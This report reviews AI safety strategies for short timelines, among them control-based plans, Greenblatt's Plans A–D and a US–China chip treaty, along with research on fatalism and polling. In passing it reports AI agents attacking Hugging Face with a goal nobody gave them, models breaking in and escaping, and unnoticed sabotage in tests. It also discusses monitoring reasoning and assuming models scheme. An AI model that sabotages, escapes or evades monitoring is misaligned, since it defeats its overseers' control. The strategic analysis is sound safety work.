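The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that companies might accept conditional limits. It also assumed that people would need AI's help to solve alignment in time, and that they could describe the problems clearly enough for AI to work on them. Safety researchers therefore invested heavily in Anthropic, tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for controlling existing models. They also explored mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, hoping that AI could do much of that research later.

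A plan like this needs every step to succeed. If each of the three steps had an independent 70% chance of success, the plan would have a 34% chance. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes the same criticism of Google's April 2025 safety plan, which depends on at least eight conditions. Even if each condition were 90% likely and independent of the others, there would be only a 43% chance that all eight held. Alternatives help a great deal. If two independent methods each have a 50% chance of working, there is a 75% chance that at least one works.

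Even supporters of this approach did not think it was safe enough. *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, a 2023 talk, discussed an earlier version. The speaker later admitted to having lost sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of AI takeover is. The figure had felt low because the speaker's estimate used to be much higher.

Only part of the field followed the 2024 plan. A reader of the April essays called it "the Constellation Plan", after a research centre in Berkeley, and pointed out that other groups had been working to keep different plans possible. The failure of the 2024 plan would therefore not mean that every plan had failed.

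### What had gone wrong by April 2026

The second part of *Have we already lost?* lists five disappointments. Among them, companies had weakened their safety policies or written loose ones from the start, and many of those policies never mentioned withdrawing a model. AI had also progressed so quickly that the author could no longer rule out full automation of coding by 2028.

Several of the most ambitious research programmes had tried to solve large parts of alignment rigorously, and none had produced a major success. This mattered less to a plan that relied on rougher methods, but it removed one of the alternatives to such a plan.

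The author also thought the safety community had lost its independence, because Anthropic now employed most of its talent, weighted by skill. If Anthropic is wrong about an important question, or if profit and status distort its judgement, fewer capable people outside the company can correct it. Readers called this an exaggeration, since many safety organisations are independent of Anthropic. One thought the claim was false for governance and public opinion but plausible for technical research. Another explained that much of the behaviour worth studying does not appear in small models, and the largest developers do not publish everything they learn.

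The last disappointment was that the US administration openly opposed "AI safety", had revoked earlier measures and had antagonised allies whose cooperation an international agreement might need. One reader objected to the essay's description of the administration as stupid and corrupt, saying that such insults make it harder to win over the half of voters who support the administration.

The judgement on company promises now looks a little too pessimistic. Four months later, OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, as its safety policy required, so at least one company has kept a voluntary commitment when doing so put it at a disadvantage. But the 2024 plan depended on companies stopping for long enough to make real progress on alignment, and no company has done that.

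### The reasons for hope after the summer

The third part of *Have we already lost?* explains why the author still had hope. The most important reason was that improvised methods of alignment and control had kept working on more capable models than some people expected. Models were bad at acting covertly without much prompting, and at least OpenAI's models wrote fairly honest reasoning. The author had not seen models coherently pursue particular goals or deliberately sabotage a developer's work.

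The attack on Hugging Face in July weakens that argument, because hundreds of agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them. But the goal was narrow, and the attack is not evidence that they shared a lasting aim of their own. The real incidents companies disclosed were mostly break-ins and escapes, while Astra's unnoticed sabotage happened in tests.

Astra also weakened the argument from honest reasoning, because its written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The author had warned in a footnote that monitorability might be fragile, but was reassured by OpenAI's serious efforts to preserve it. Despite those efforts, it declined substantially within five months.

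Other hopes have held up better. The author expected fast progress to make people more reasonable, because they respond better to concrete dangers than to abstract arguments. The summer's pauses and the employees' letter on pacing fit that expectation. The author also counted on public distrust of AI, which remains strong but may not lead to useful policy, because most people worry more about jobs and electricity than about losing control of AI.

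Anthropic has remained competitive, as the author hoped. But some strategies that depend on Anthropic require it to lead by six months to a year, and Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The author also thought that European governments, after their dispute with the United States over Greenland, might take drastic action if they became convinced of the danger. A reader asked how a European leader could slow Anthropic down and suggested that the best opportunity might be the Dutch equipment that chip factories need. So far the EU has instead postponed some of its own AI rules.

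The author's "no" is still justified, because the incidents did not close off every option. But they make the second step of the 2024 plan harder, since it depends on getting trustworthy work from models that people can supervise. In the third essay, the author promised a new plan for the following day. The three essays do not contain one, but other researchers had already written plans for a very early arrival.

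### Plans for two or three years

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research imagines a developer that expects to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI able to replace a top researcher) by 2027. The company offers to follow his plan but will not accept a delay of more than three months, and he asks what he should tell it. He assumes nobody will stop racing, no major breakthrough in alignment will come, and governments will change little.

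He sets two minimum goals. First, the company must protect its models from theft and escape, reaching at least level four on a five-level security scale. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be scheming successfully. If the company meets both goals, that AI might do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, and the company could use the results to make the next system safe.

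Hobbhahn's first priorities are security, better tests, close monitoring and a much deeper understanding of scheming. He wants developers to keep models' reasoning readable, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary use and makes high-stakes use up to five times as expensive. If reasoning becomes unreadable anyway, he wants them to rely mainly on control, which means assuming that a model is scheming and limiting the damage it could do. He gives lower priority to fundamental work on interpretability and on supervising smarter systems, because he considers it too risky a bet with so little time left.

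The fallback is a strength because the plan could still work without readable reasoning. The plan would fail if control did not work on the first automated researchers, or if a company's leaders used them mainly to build more capable models. Hobbhahn also notices an inconsistency, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to make sacrifices to keep reasoning readable.

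A reader who liked the plan noted that it omits governments. If officials might act, a plan for the same two or three years should include explaining the dangers to specific officials, preparing for emergencies and drafting proposals they could use after an alarming event. It should also cover what trailing companies do if one developer gets far ahead, such as whether they should merge with it. Hobbhahn's assumption was reasonable in January 2025, but it looks too strong after the political changes of late 2026.

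*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, written at about the same time, did expect governments to act. It forecast that the US government would take control of AI companies in late 2026, almost to the point of nationalising them. It therefore recommended preparing plans for such a takeover and making sure that safety experts kept their jobs. It advised individuals to join the few organisations that would have influence, skip preparatory steps wherever possible, and postpone anything that could wait until after AGI.

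Almost none of that government takeover has happened. The companies signed a voluntary accord instead, so anyone who had prepared only for nationalisation would have prepared for the wrong event. The forecast of AGI by the end of 2027 may prove more accurate. In a note added on 17 November 2026, the author returned to roughly that date, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

One reader asked why the author felt able to influence a future so close. The reader suspected that the outcome was already settled, or that one person could change the odds by at most 0.1%, which would be meaningless when the choice was between extinction and survival. The author answered that many research areas could still use more people, that policy had room for far more, and that each newcomer adds a larger share when the field is small. By the earlier calculation of expected lives, even a 0.1% change would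 matter a great deal.

### A plan fitted to one political moment

*The Game Board has been Flipped* (2025) appeared a week after President Trump returned to office. It argued that his presidency, forecasts that advanced AI would arrive sooner, and the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had made many existing strategies obsolete. It gave priority to taking jobs at leading developers, building ties with the administration and explaining the dangers to the public, especially influential conservatives. It gave less priority to working with the EU and Britain, appealing to the American left, seeking strict federal legislation and starting any project that would take several years.

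Nearly two years later, some of this advice has held up. The essay predicted that developers would use their best models internally for longer, so laws that apply only when a model is released would miss the most dangerous models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Amodei now wants the law to cover internal use. The essay also suggested that Trump might be unusually well placed to reach an agreement with China. His government has since begun a dialogue with Beijing, but it does not limit AI development.

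Other parts of the essay have aged badly. The author thought OpenAI's spending might give it a decisive advantage and doubted that Anthropic was a true competitor. He or she also gave Democrats a 20% chance of winning the Senate in 2026, and they won both chambers. The essay's warning against alienating the left limited the damage, but anyone who dropped those contacts entirely would now be rebuilding them just as Congress became more likely to act. A strategy that depends on current politicians and companies can go out of date even when its timeline is right.

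### How much political will each plan needs

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research organises plans by the political will they would need and matches each level of will to the time it would allow.

| Plan | Support it needs | Extra time for safety | How people would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety research while capabilities grow slowly under control |
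| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A concentrated effort on safety |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months of its lead | A quick and rough handover of research to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Whatever the team can do with limited computing power |

As support falls, people have to drop work that takes time and rely sooner on AI they understand less well. Plan C also fails if the leading company has no lead it can give up, and Plan B fails if a foreign rival is only a few months behind. If the United States led China by 6 to 12 months, Amodei's usual upper estimate, it could not carry out most versions of Plan B unless it lengthened that lead or China also slowed down.

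Anthropic's current conduct falls between Plans C and D. Its six-week delay is shorter than Plan C's minimum of two months, but it has moved far more staff to safety and security than the small team with little support in Plan D. Other developers have announced less.

### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which had earlier published *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040*, which describes a scenario called Plan A in which governments do nearly everything they can. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, counts Greenblatt among the people behind it. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and the AI Futures Project describes it as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

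Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains the agreement. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design and make them. They would then use customer records and the high power consumption of large data centres to find existing chips. The group estimates that the governments could locate 98.5% of these. All the chips, new and existing, would go to data centres that both sides can inspect, so neither has to trust the other.

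In the early 2030s, both countries advance AI at the same pace, as fast as they safely can. They stop in the middle of the decade, when AI is at about the level of the best human minds, and use it to work on alignment. Safety at this stage depends mainly on control. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the model does.

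The plan does not aim for the longest possible delay. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, so one that only postpones the problem may end with the race starting again. China or the United States could hide the remaining 1.5% of chips and might use them to develop a decisive weapon after more than ten years. Ordinary hardware also keeps improving, and once a university's computers can train dangerous AI, nobody can monitor every place where someone might train it.

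Even with the slowdown, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. This growth funds a large income for everyone. The scenario's claim that caution would sacrifice little therefore depends on AI being as powerful as the group expects.

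The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret programme that broke the agreement would have less than a 10% chance of victory, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. One reader replies that China could sign, cheat and still benefit, because the agreement would slow America down whether or not the secret programme succeeded. But China could also lose that benefit if inspectors discovered the cheating. Its decision would therefore depend on how likely discovery is and how much it would lose, as well as on the programme's chance of success.

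Another objection is that the plan restricts hardware but leaves research free. If researchers keep publishing ideas, somebody may find a way to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and inspecting data centres would not stop that. The reader who raised this wants legal limits on sharing AI research, like those on military radar. One of the scenario's authors replied that such limits would also make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Others think that most improvements in methods depend on large amounts of computing power, so a strict cap on chips would slow them too. One estimated that a cap alone could provide a delay of 15 to 30 years.

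The scenario also includes Plan S, a much longer halt, which one author says might be better than Plan A. The choice between them depends on how hard alignment is. If ten years and a lot of AI labour are enough to solve it, a longer halt mostly adds the risk that the agreement will collapse. If alignment is far harder, Plan A halts too briefly before continuing towards superintelligence.

Plan A has already become harder to carry out in time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology for monitoring data centres needs another one to two years of development, so counting from July 2026, it would be ready in mid-2027 at the earliest. The AI Futures Project's own November forecast is that superhuman AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The two governments might therefore need a cruder pause before they could verify a lasting agreement. Both would also have to want an agreement, and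 the scenario assumes that American leaders make good decisions.

### Research or political will

Some campaigners think the field already knows enough to act and that the real constraint is political will. Gabriel Alfour created the Direct Institutional Plan, a campaign by the advocacy group ControlAI to brief lawmakers on the risk of extinction. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most policymakers have never heard of this risk. He says other organisations worry too much about seeming respectable because they act as though officials had heard the argument and needed persuading. He has an obvious interest in saying so, since his own plan is meant to solve this problem, but his claim is easy to test by asking policymakers what they have heard.

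Raising awareness of AI's risks may not be enough. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could direct people's anger into politics. Frightened people who see no useful way to act may turn to other means, including violence.

Greenblatt's plans suggest a way to compare campaigning with research. If *P*(*w*) is the chance of each level of political will and *R*(*w*) is the risk of takeover at that level, then

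total risk = Σ *P*(*w*) × *R*(*w*).

Campaigning tries to change *P*, and research tries to lower *R*. Suppose the chances of Plans A to D are 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%, and the risks under them are 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. These numbers are invented. The total risk is 37.5%. A campaign that moved five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan B would reduce it by

0.05 × (50 − 20) = 1.5 points.

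Research that cut the risk under Plan D from 50% to 47% would achieve exactly as much, because there is a 50% chance of ending up in Plan D.

The two kinds of work also depend on each other. If researchers could do nothing useful with extra time, the risk would be about the same under every plan, and a campaign for more time would achieve little. Without political will, researchers may find a danger but be unable to make anyone stop. The case for campaigning is therefore strongest where developers do not use safeguards that have already been tested, as with OpenAI's monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face.

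### Strategies that ignore the date

Some supporters of an indefinite pause argue that strategy should hardly depend on timelines. In their view, the danger has been too great and too close for years, so another revised forecast is no reason to change course, and a plan that has to change with every new model was always too fragile. They have seen people abandon promising projects that would peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. Much of a project's benefit also comes before it is finished, so it can still be valuable if advanced AI arrives early.

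Their opponents agree that planning for a single median year is a mistake, but still find forecasts useful. Officials who would otherwise focus on other problems have taken AI more seriously because of measured trends. A specific forecast can also help people who have a vague sense that disaster is inevitable, by giving them something definite to prepare for or dispute.

The demand for a pause depends less on dates than most plans do, because it makes sense whether dangerous AI is two years away or ten. But the date still affects the chance of winning a pause. A popular movement that needs until 2029 to change the law will be too late if AI takes over in 2027, and the leverage calculations earlier in this report apply to campaigners as much as to researchers. A fairer version of the argument is that people should prefer work that is useful across many dates and change course only when new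 evidence would alter the ranking of their options.

### What most of the plans have in common

| Action | Plan of 2024 | Hobbhahn | *The Game Board has been Flipped* | *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* | AI Futures Project's Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for safety work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control models that may be misaligned | Yes | Yes | Not a main part | Yes | Yes |
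| Protect models from theft | Not a main part | Essential | Doubts it is possible in time | Essential | Yes |
| Test models or demonstrate dangers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work inside frontier developers | Yes, mainly Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a main part |
| Prepare for a pause or government control | Through company promises | Company leaders agree what evidence would stop them | Through policies that suit Republicans | Through plans for a government takeover | Through a treaty with China |

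Control, security and testing are useful across the widest range of possible arrival dates for advanced AI. They could reduce the harm if it arrives early, and inspectors would need them under a later treaty. Deciding in advance what would trigger a pause is similarly useful, because the decision can be kept until it is needed.

Some actions are worthwhile only if AI arrives soon. Skipping a degree, spending savings quickly, building relationships with officials in the current administration and leaving AGI to solve every problem that can wait all lose much of their value if AI takes another ten years. Other actions need a long delay. In the debate over *AI 2040*, one reader wanted to use a long halt to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. Kokotajlo thought it almost impossible to raise the intelligence of most of the population in less than 30 years.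 Fundamental interpretability research may also need more time than an early arrival would allow, though it could succeed in much less than 30 years.

The agreement between these five plans is weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be, because the researchers who wrote them read and influence one another. Greenblatt, for instance, commented on Hobbhahn's draft and worked on the AI Futures Project's plan. In all five plans, AI helps with safety work, and in most it does a large share of the research. Experiments so far support relying on AI for problems that a computer can score, but not for research that needs judgement. If AI cannot do that research reliably, most of these plans will fail for the same reason. To have real alternatives, the field also needs some people working on plans that would give human researchers decades, such as Plan S, even if few of those people expect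 governments to agree to one.

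## How the belief that nothing can be done affects what people do

All of these plans need people to carry them out, and people who think nothing can help may not try. So despair can change the outcome even when it is unwarranted. Psychologists have studied how alarming and hopeless messages affect behaviour, mostly in climate change research. Frightening messages make people more willing to talk about a danger, but little evidence suggests they make people work harder against it. Messages about what people can achieve together have done better, at least in the short term.

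### Fatalism, efficacy and learned helplessness

*Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Hayes and Clerk, 2021) defines fatalism as the belief that one's actions have little or no effect on important outcomes. Anyone who believes that responsible AI development is futile is a fatalist about AI in this sense, whether or not that belief is correct. The definition excludes pessimists who still think careful work improves the odds of a good outcome.

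Perceived efficacy is the opposite of fatalism. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, distinguish self-efficacy, the belief that you can take an action, from response efficacy, the belief that the action would make a difference. An engineer may be sure she can build a better test for deception but doubt that her company would act on the result. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group can bring about change.

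Learned helplessness can develop when people repeatedly experience failures they could not prevent. They may then stop trying, even when circumstances change and effort would work. For example, a campaigner who saw no developer respond to the 2023 pause letter might ignore Congress in 2027, although Congress has become more likely to act.

### Alarming messages about the climate

Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these experiments, with 59,440 people in 63 countries, and reported it in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They randomly assigned each person to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-searching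 task, and each completed page paid for a real tree.

Of 11 exercises tested, a gloomy message about the consequences of climate change raised willingness to share information the most, by about 12 percentage points. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group, and it reduced policy support among those whose belief in climate change was low or moderate. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, but only by 2.3 points. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support the most, but only by 2.6 points. None of the exercises increased tree planting.

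Learned helplessness might explain the drop in planting, if the message made planting a few trees seem pointless. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Fatigue is another possible explanation, because the exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, and people may have run out of patience before they reached the planting task, which came last. But some of the reductions remained after the team accounted for how long the exercises took. About half of all participants finished all eight pages of the task, so no message could have made them do more.

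Two smaller studies also give little evidence that gloomy messages motivate people. In *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity*, doom-and-gloom arguments did not persuade more people to take part in an effortful task than neutral information did. When the researchers pooled all their experiments, the gloomy arguments slightly reduced participation. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) asked 521 British adults to rate headlines. People who found the doom headlines more manipulative intended to do less for the environment. But everyone saw both doom headlines and ordinary ones, so the study cannot show that doom headlines lowered people's intentions. People who care less about the climate may be more suspicious of such headlines.

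### Telling people that a danger is unstoppable

Hayes and Clerk tested a hopeless message, which is closer to the futility claim than one that is only alarming. On 27 March 2020, they had some Americans read an essay calling COVID-19 unstoppable and others read an essay arguing that social distancing works. A third group read nothing. Both essays opened with the same frightening paragraph about the virus.

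Among the 851 people in the analysis, the "unstoppable" essay made its readers slightly more fatalistic, and the hopeful essay made its readers slightly less fatalistic. The hopeful essay also raised support for social distancing and similar measures by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Support was the same among people who read the unstoppable essay as among people who read nothing.

The study may have missed an effect because it was too small to reliably detect the drop in support expected from the unstoppable essay. More fatalistic people supported the measures less, with a correlation of −0.78, but the essay raised fatalism by only 0.17 standard deviations, so the expected drop was about 0.17 × 0.78 = 0.13 standard deviations. The essay's frightening opening may also have increased support while the rest reduced it. The correlation probably exaggerates the link because the two questionnaires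 asked about similar things, one asking whether social distancing was a bad way to fight the virus and the other whether people planned to keep their distance.

People in this study could feel largely powerless without giving up. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 4.1 to the statement that forces they could not influence controlled the spread of the virus, but only 2.4 to the statement that there was no point in even trying to stop it.

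More fatalistic people were also more depressed but less afraid. Hayes and Clerk cite research suggesting that people can be motivated to feel helpless, because helplessness justifies inaction and relieves anxiety. Despair about AI may attract some people for the same reason, so they should check despairing arguments as carefully as comforting ones.

The hopeful essay's benefit is consistent with the results of a much larger American experiment. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 messages about climate change on 31,324 people. The most consistently effective message described successful campaigns and told people that taking part would make them happier. It raised a measure of public advocacy, such as joining groups and attending marches, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy by 6. A message that combined threat and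 injustice with possible solutions had smaller effects.

But much of this advocacy consisted of promises. When people could write a real letter to their representative, a patriotic message worked best. Too few people answered a survey two weeks later to show whether any of the effects lasted.

### Whether the results apply to AI

AI differs from climate change in ways that could weaken or reverse these effects. Average belief in climate change across the 63 countries was already about 86%, while the idea that AI could escape human control is new to many people. Planting a tree is a small private act, but slowing AI depends heavily on a limited number of researchers, executives and officials. They know more about the subject than online volunteers, and they make decisions over months or years. A frightened engineer might also join a frontier developer, hoping to build AI more safely than its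 rivals, and the climate experiments had no obvious equivalent to that response.

The best experiments on AI itself measured concern rather than despair. In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, some about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and some about benefits, while others saw no headlines. Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which remained higher than concern about existential risk.

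This is good evidence against the worry that talk of extinction distracts the public from other problems, but it does not show whether such talk makes people give up. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI or support AI regulation, but in the main text of their article they report only the effects on perceived risk.

### What the public wants and what it expects

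Most Americans want more caution, and they wanted it before the attack on Hugging Face. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% said too slowly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the autumn poll, 64% called AI development "too fast" and about eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

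Most people do not want to end AI development, though. In a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that a majority wanted expert-level AI either never or only after developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. Because one answer option combined these two views, the result does not show how many people held each.

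There is much less evidence about what people think is *possible*. The closest figure comes from a January Fox News poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only 36% were confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI, compared with 39% in 2023. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the three-point drop could easily be chance, but confidence was low in both years. Someone could doubt that officials will regulate AI well and still believe that regulation would help.

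RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* claims that the public sees AI's expansion as "all but inevitable", based on a survey in which 63% expected to use AI tools more in the future. But people can expect to use a product more without believing that nobody can control how companies build it. Some people are fatalistic about AI. A Minnesota truck driver told the pollsters behind the autumn survey that he could do nothing to control it, and added, "It's going to evolve."

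The expectations of people inside frontier developers matter more for a voluntary slowdown. The employees' letter on pacing shows that more than a thousand of them wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues thought one could work.

### When pessimism about others comes true

Believing that alignment is impossible may discourage people from working on it, but the belief doesn't itself make a model misaligned. Beliefs about cooperation have a more direct effect. If everyone expects everyone else to refuse, even people who would gladly have cooperated don't, which makes the expectation correct.

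Suppose 100 researchers are deciding whether to refuse work on a dangerous project. Ten will refuse whatever the others do. Another 30 will refuse if they expect at least 30 people to refuse in total, and 40 more will refuse if they expect at least 40. The other 20 will never refuse.

| Number everyone expects | Who joins | Number who actually join |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 | The 10 who need no company | 10 |
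| 30 to 39 | Those 10, and the 30 who need at least 30 | 40 |
| 40 or more | Everyone except the 20 who never join | 80 |

If the researchers expect 20 people to join, only 10 do. The next time they expect 10, and 10 join. If they instead start by expecting 30, 40 join. The next time they expect 40, 80 join, and the number stays at 80. The same researchers, with the same values and beliefs about the danger, can therefore settle at either 10 or 80, so either a pessimist who predicts 10 or an optimist who predicts 80 can turn out to be right.

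People can escape the bad result without first becoming optimistic, for example through a pledge that takes effect only if at least 40 people sign. All 80 willing researchers can sign it safely, because none of them will have to act unless enough others do too. Demis Hassabis said at Davos that he would support a pause if every competitor joined, which describes a similar pledge with a much higher threshold. A pledge among companies would also need a way to check that everyone had stopped.

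Another method is to persuade more people to act unconditionally. If 20 of the 30 researchers in the second group decided to refuse regardless of what the others did, 30 people would refuse at the start, and others would join until the total reached 80. With only 19, the total would stop at 29. The twentieth person therefore brings in 50 others, though nobody can know in advance who that person will be. On average, each of the 20 adds 3.5 people to the total, including themselves.

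Pessimism is not always self-fulfilling. If the group of 40 needed at least 90 people, their condition could not be met, whatever people expected, because only 80 would ever join. At most 40 people would then refuse, however hopeful they were. Whether pessimism about an AI pause is correct therefore depends on the thresholds, which nobody has measured.

People often misjudge what others think. Sinclair and colleagues describe a "climate of silence", in which people who care about climate change say little because they underestimate how many others care. Goldwert and colleagues cite evidence that American policymakers underestimate their constituents' support for clean energy. In the 63-country experiment, correcting such errors had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing. But none of those outcomes required a minimum number of participants, as a strike or an industry-wide pause does,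 so the experiment was a weak test of whether accurate expectations make cooperation easier.

### Hope that distorts the forecast

The opposite mistake is to believe that the odds are good because that makes work bearable. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an employee of an AI safety organisation admits to having put the chance of catastrophe at 5–15% partly out of a wish for an "emotionally tolerable position". After the attack on Hugging Face, loss of control seemed to the writer like the default outcome unless society responded seriously. The writer was frightened but also calmer and more determined. This is one person, already committed to the cause, but the case shows that a bleaker forecast need not lead to despair. The new forecast also followed a vivid event, so it could be too bleak for equally emotional reasons.

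Motivated hope causes harm even when it keeps people working, because it leads them to choose the wrong work. Suppose one project would cut the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, but only if developers keep models' reasoning readable, while another would cut it by 1 point either way. A researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance that reasoning will stay readable should choose the second project, because the first would cut the risk by only 0.6 points in expectation. If, to keep her spirits up, she tells herself the chance is 50%, she will expect the first project to cut the risk by 1.5 points and choose it. She will work just as hard, but by her original estimate her work will cut the risk by 0.4 points less.

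### Separating the forecast from the decision

People can reduce both mistakes by making the forecast before they consider what they would have to do about it. A researcher could write down the chance of avoiding catastrophe with her team's work and without it, and ask someone with no stake in the project to criticise both numbers. She would wait until then to compare the difference between them with what she could achieve by doing something else.

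Suppose someone working on responsible AI development estimates that the chance of a good outcome is 10% with her work and 9% without it. A month later, bad news lowers the figures to 5% and 4%. The outlook is much worse, but her work still adds one percentage point, so she has no new reason to stop. If she decided based only on how hopeful she felt, she would probably give up.

She can also decide in advance what evidence would change her mind, such as a safeguard that stops working on more capable models. She is then less likely to explain away bad results because she is attached to the project, or to abandon it after one frightening week. "Death with Dignity" similarly asks people to work for better odds without pretending the odds are good.

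Motivation then has to come from something other than the forecast. Colleagues, visible progress and a fair salary can all help people keep going without changing what they believe about the odds. Public messages can also motivate people without understating the danger. A campaigner can say that the danger is severe, then name a specific action and give real evidence that it helps.
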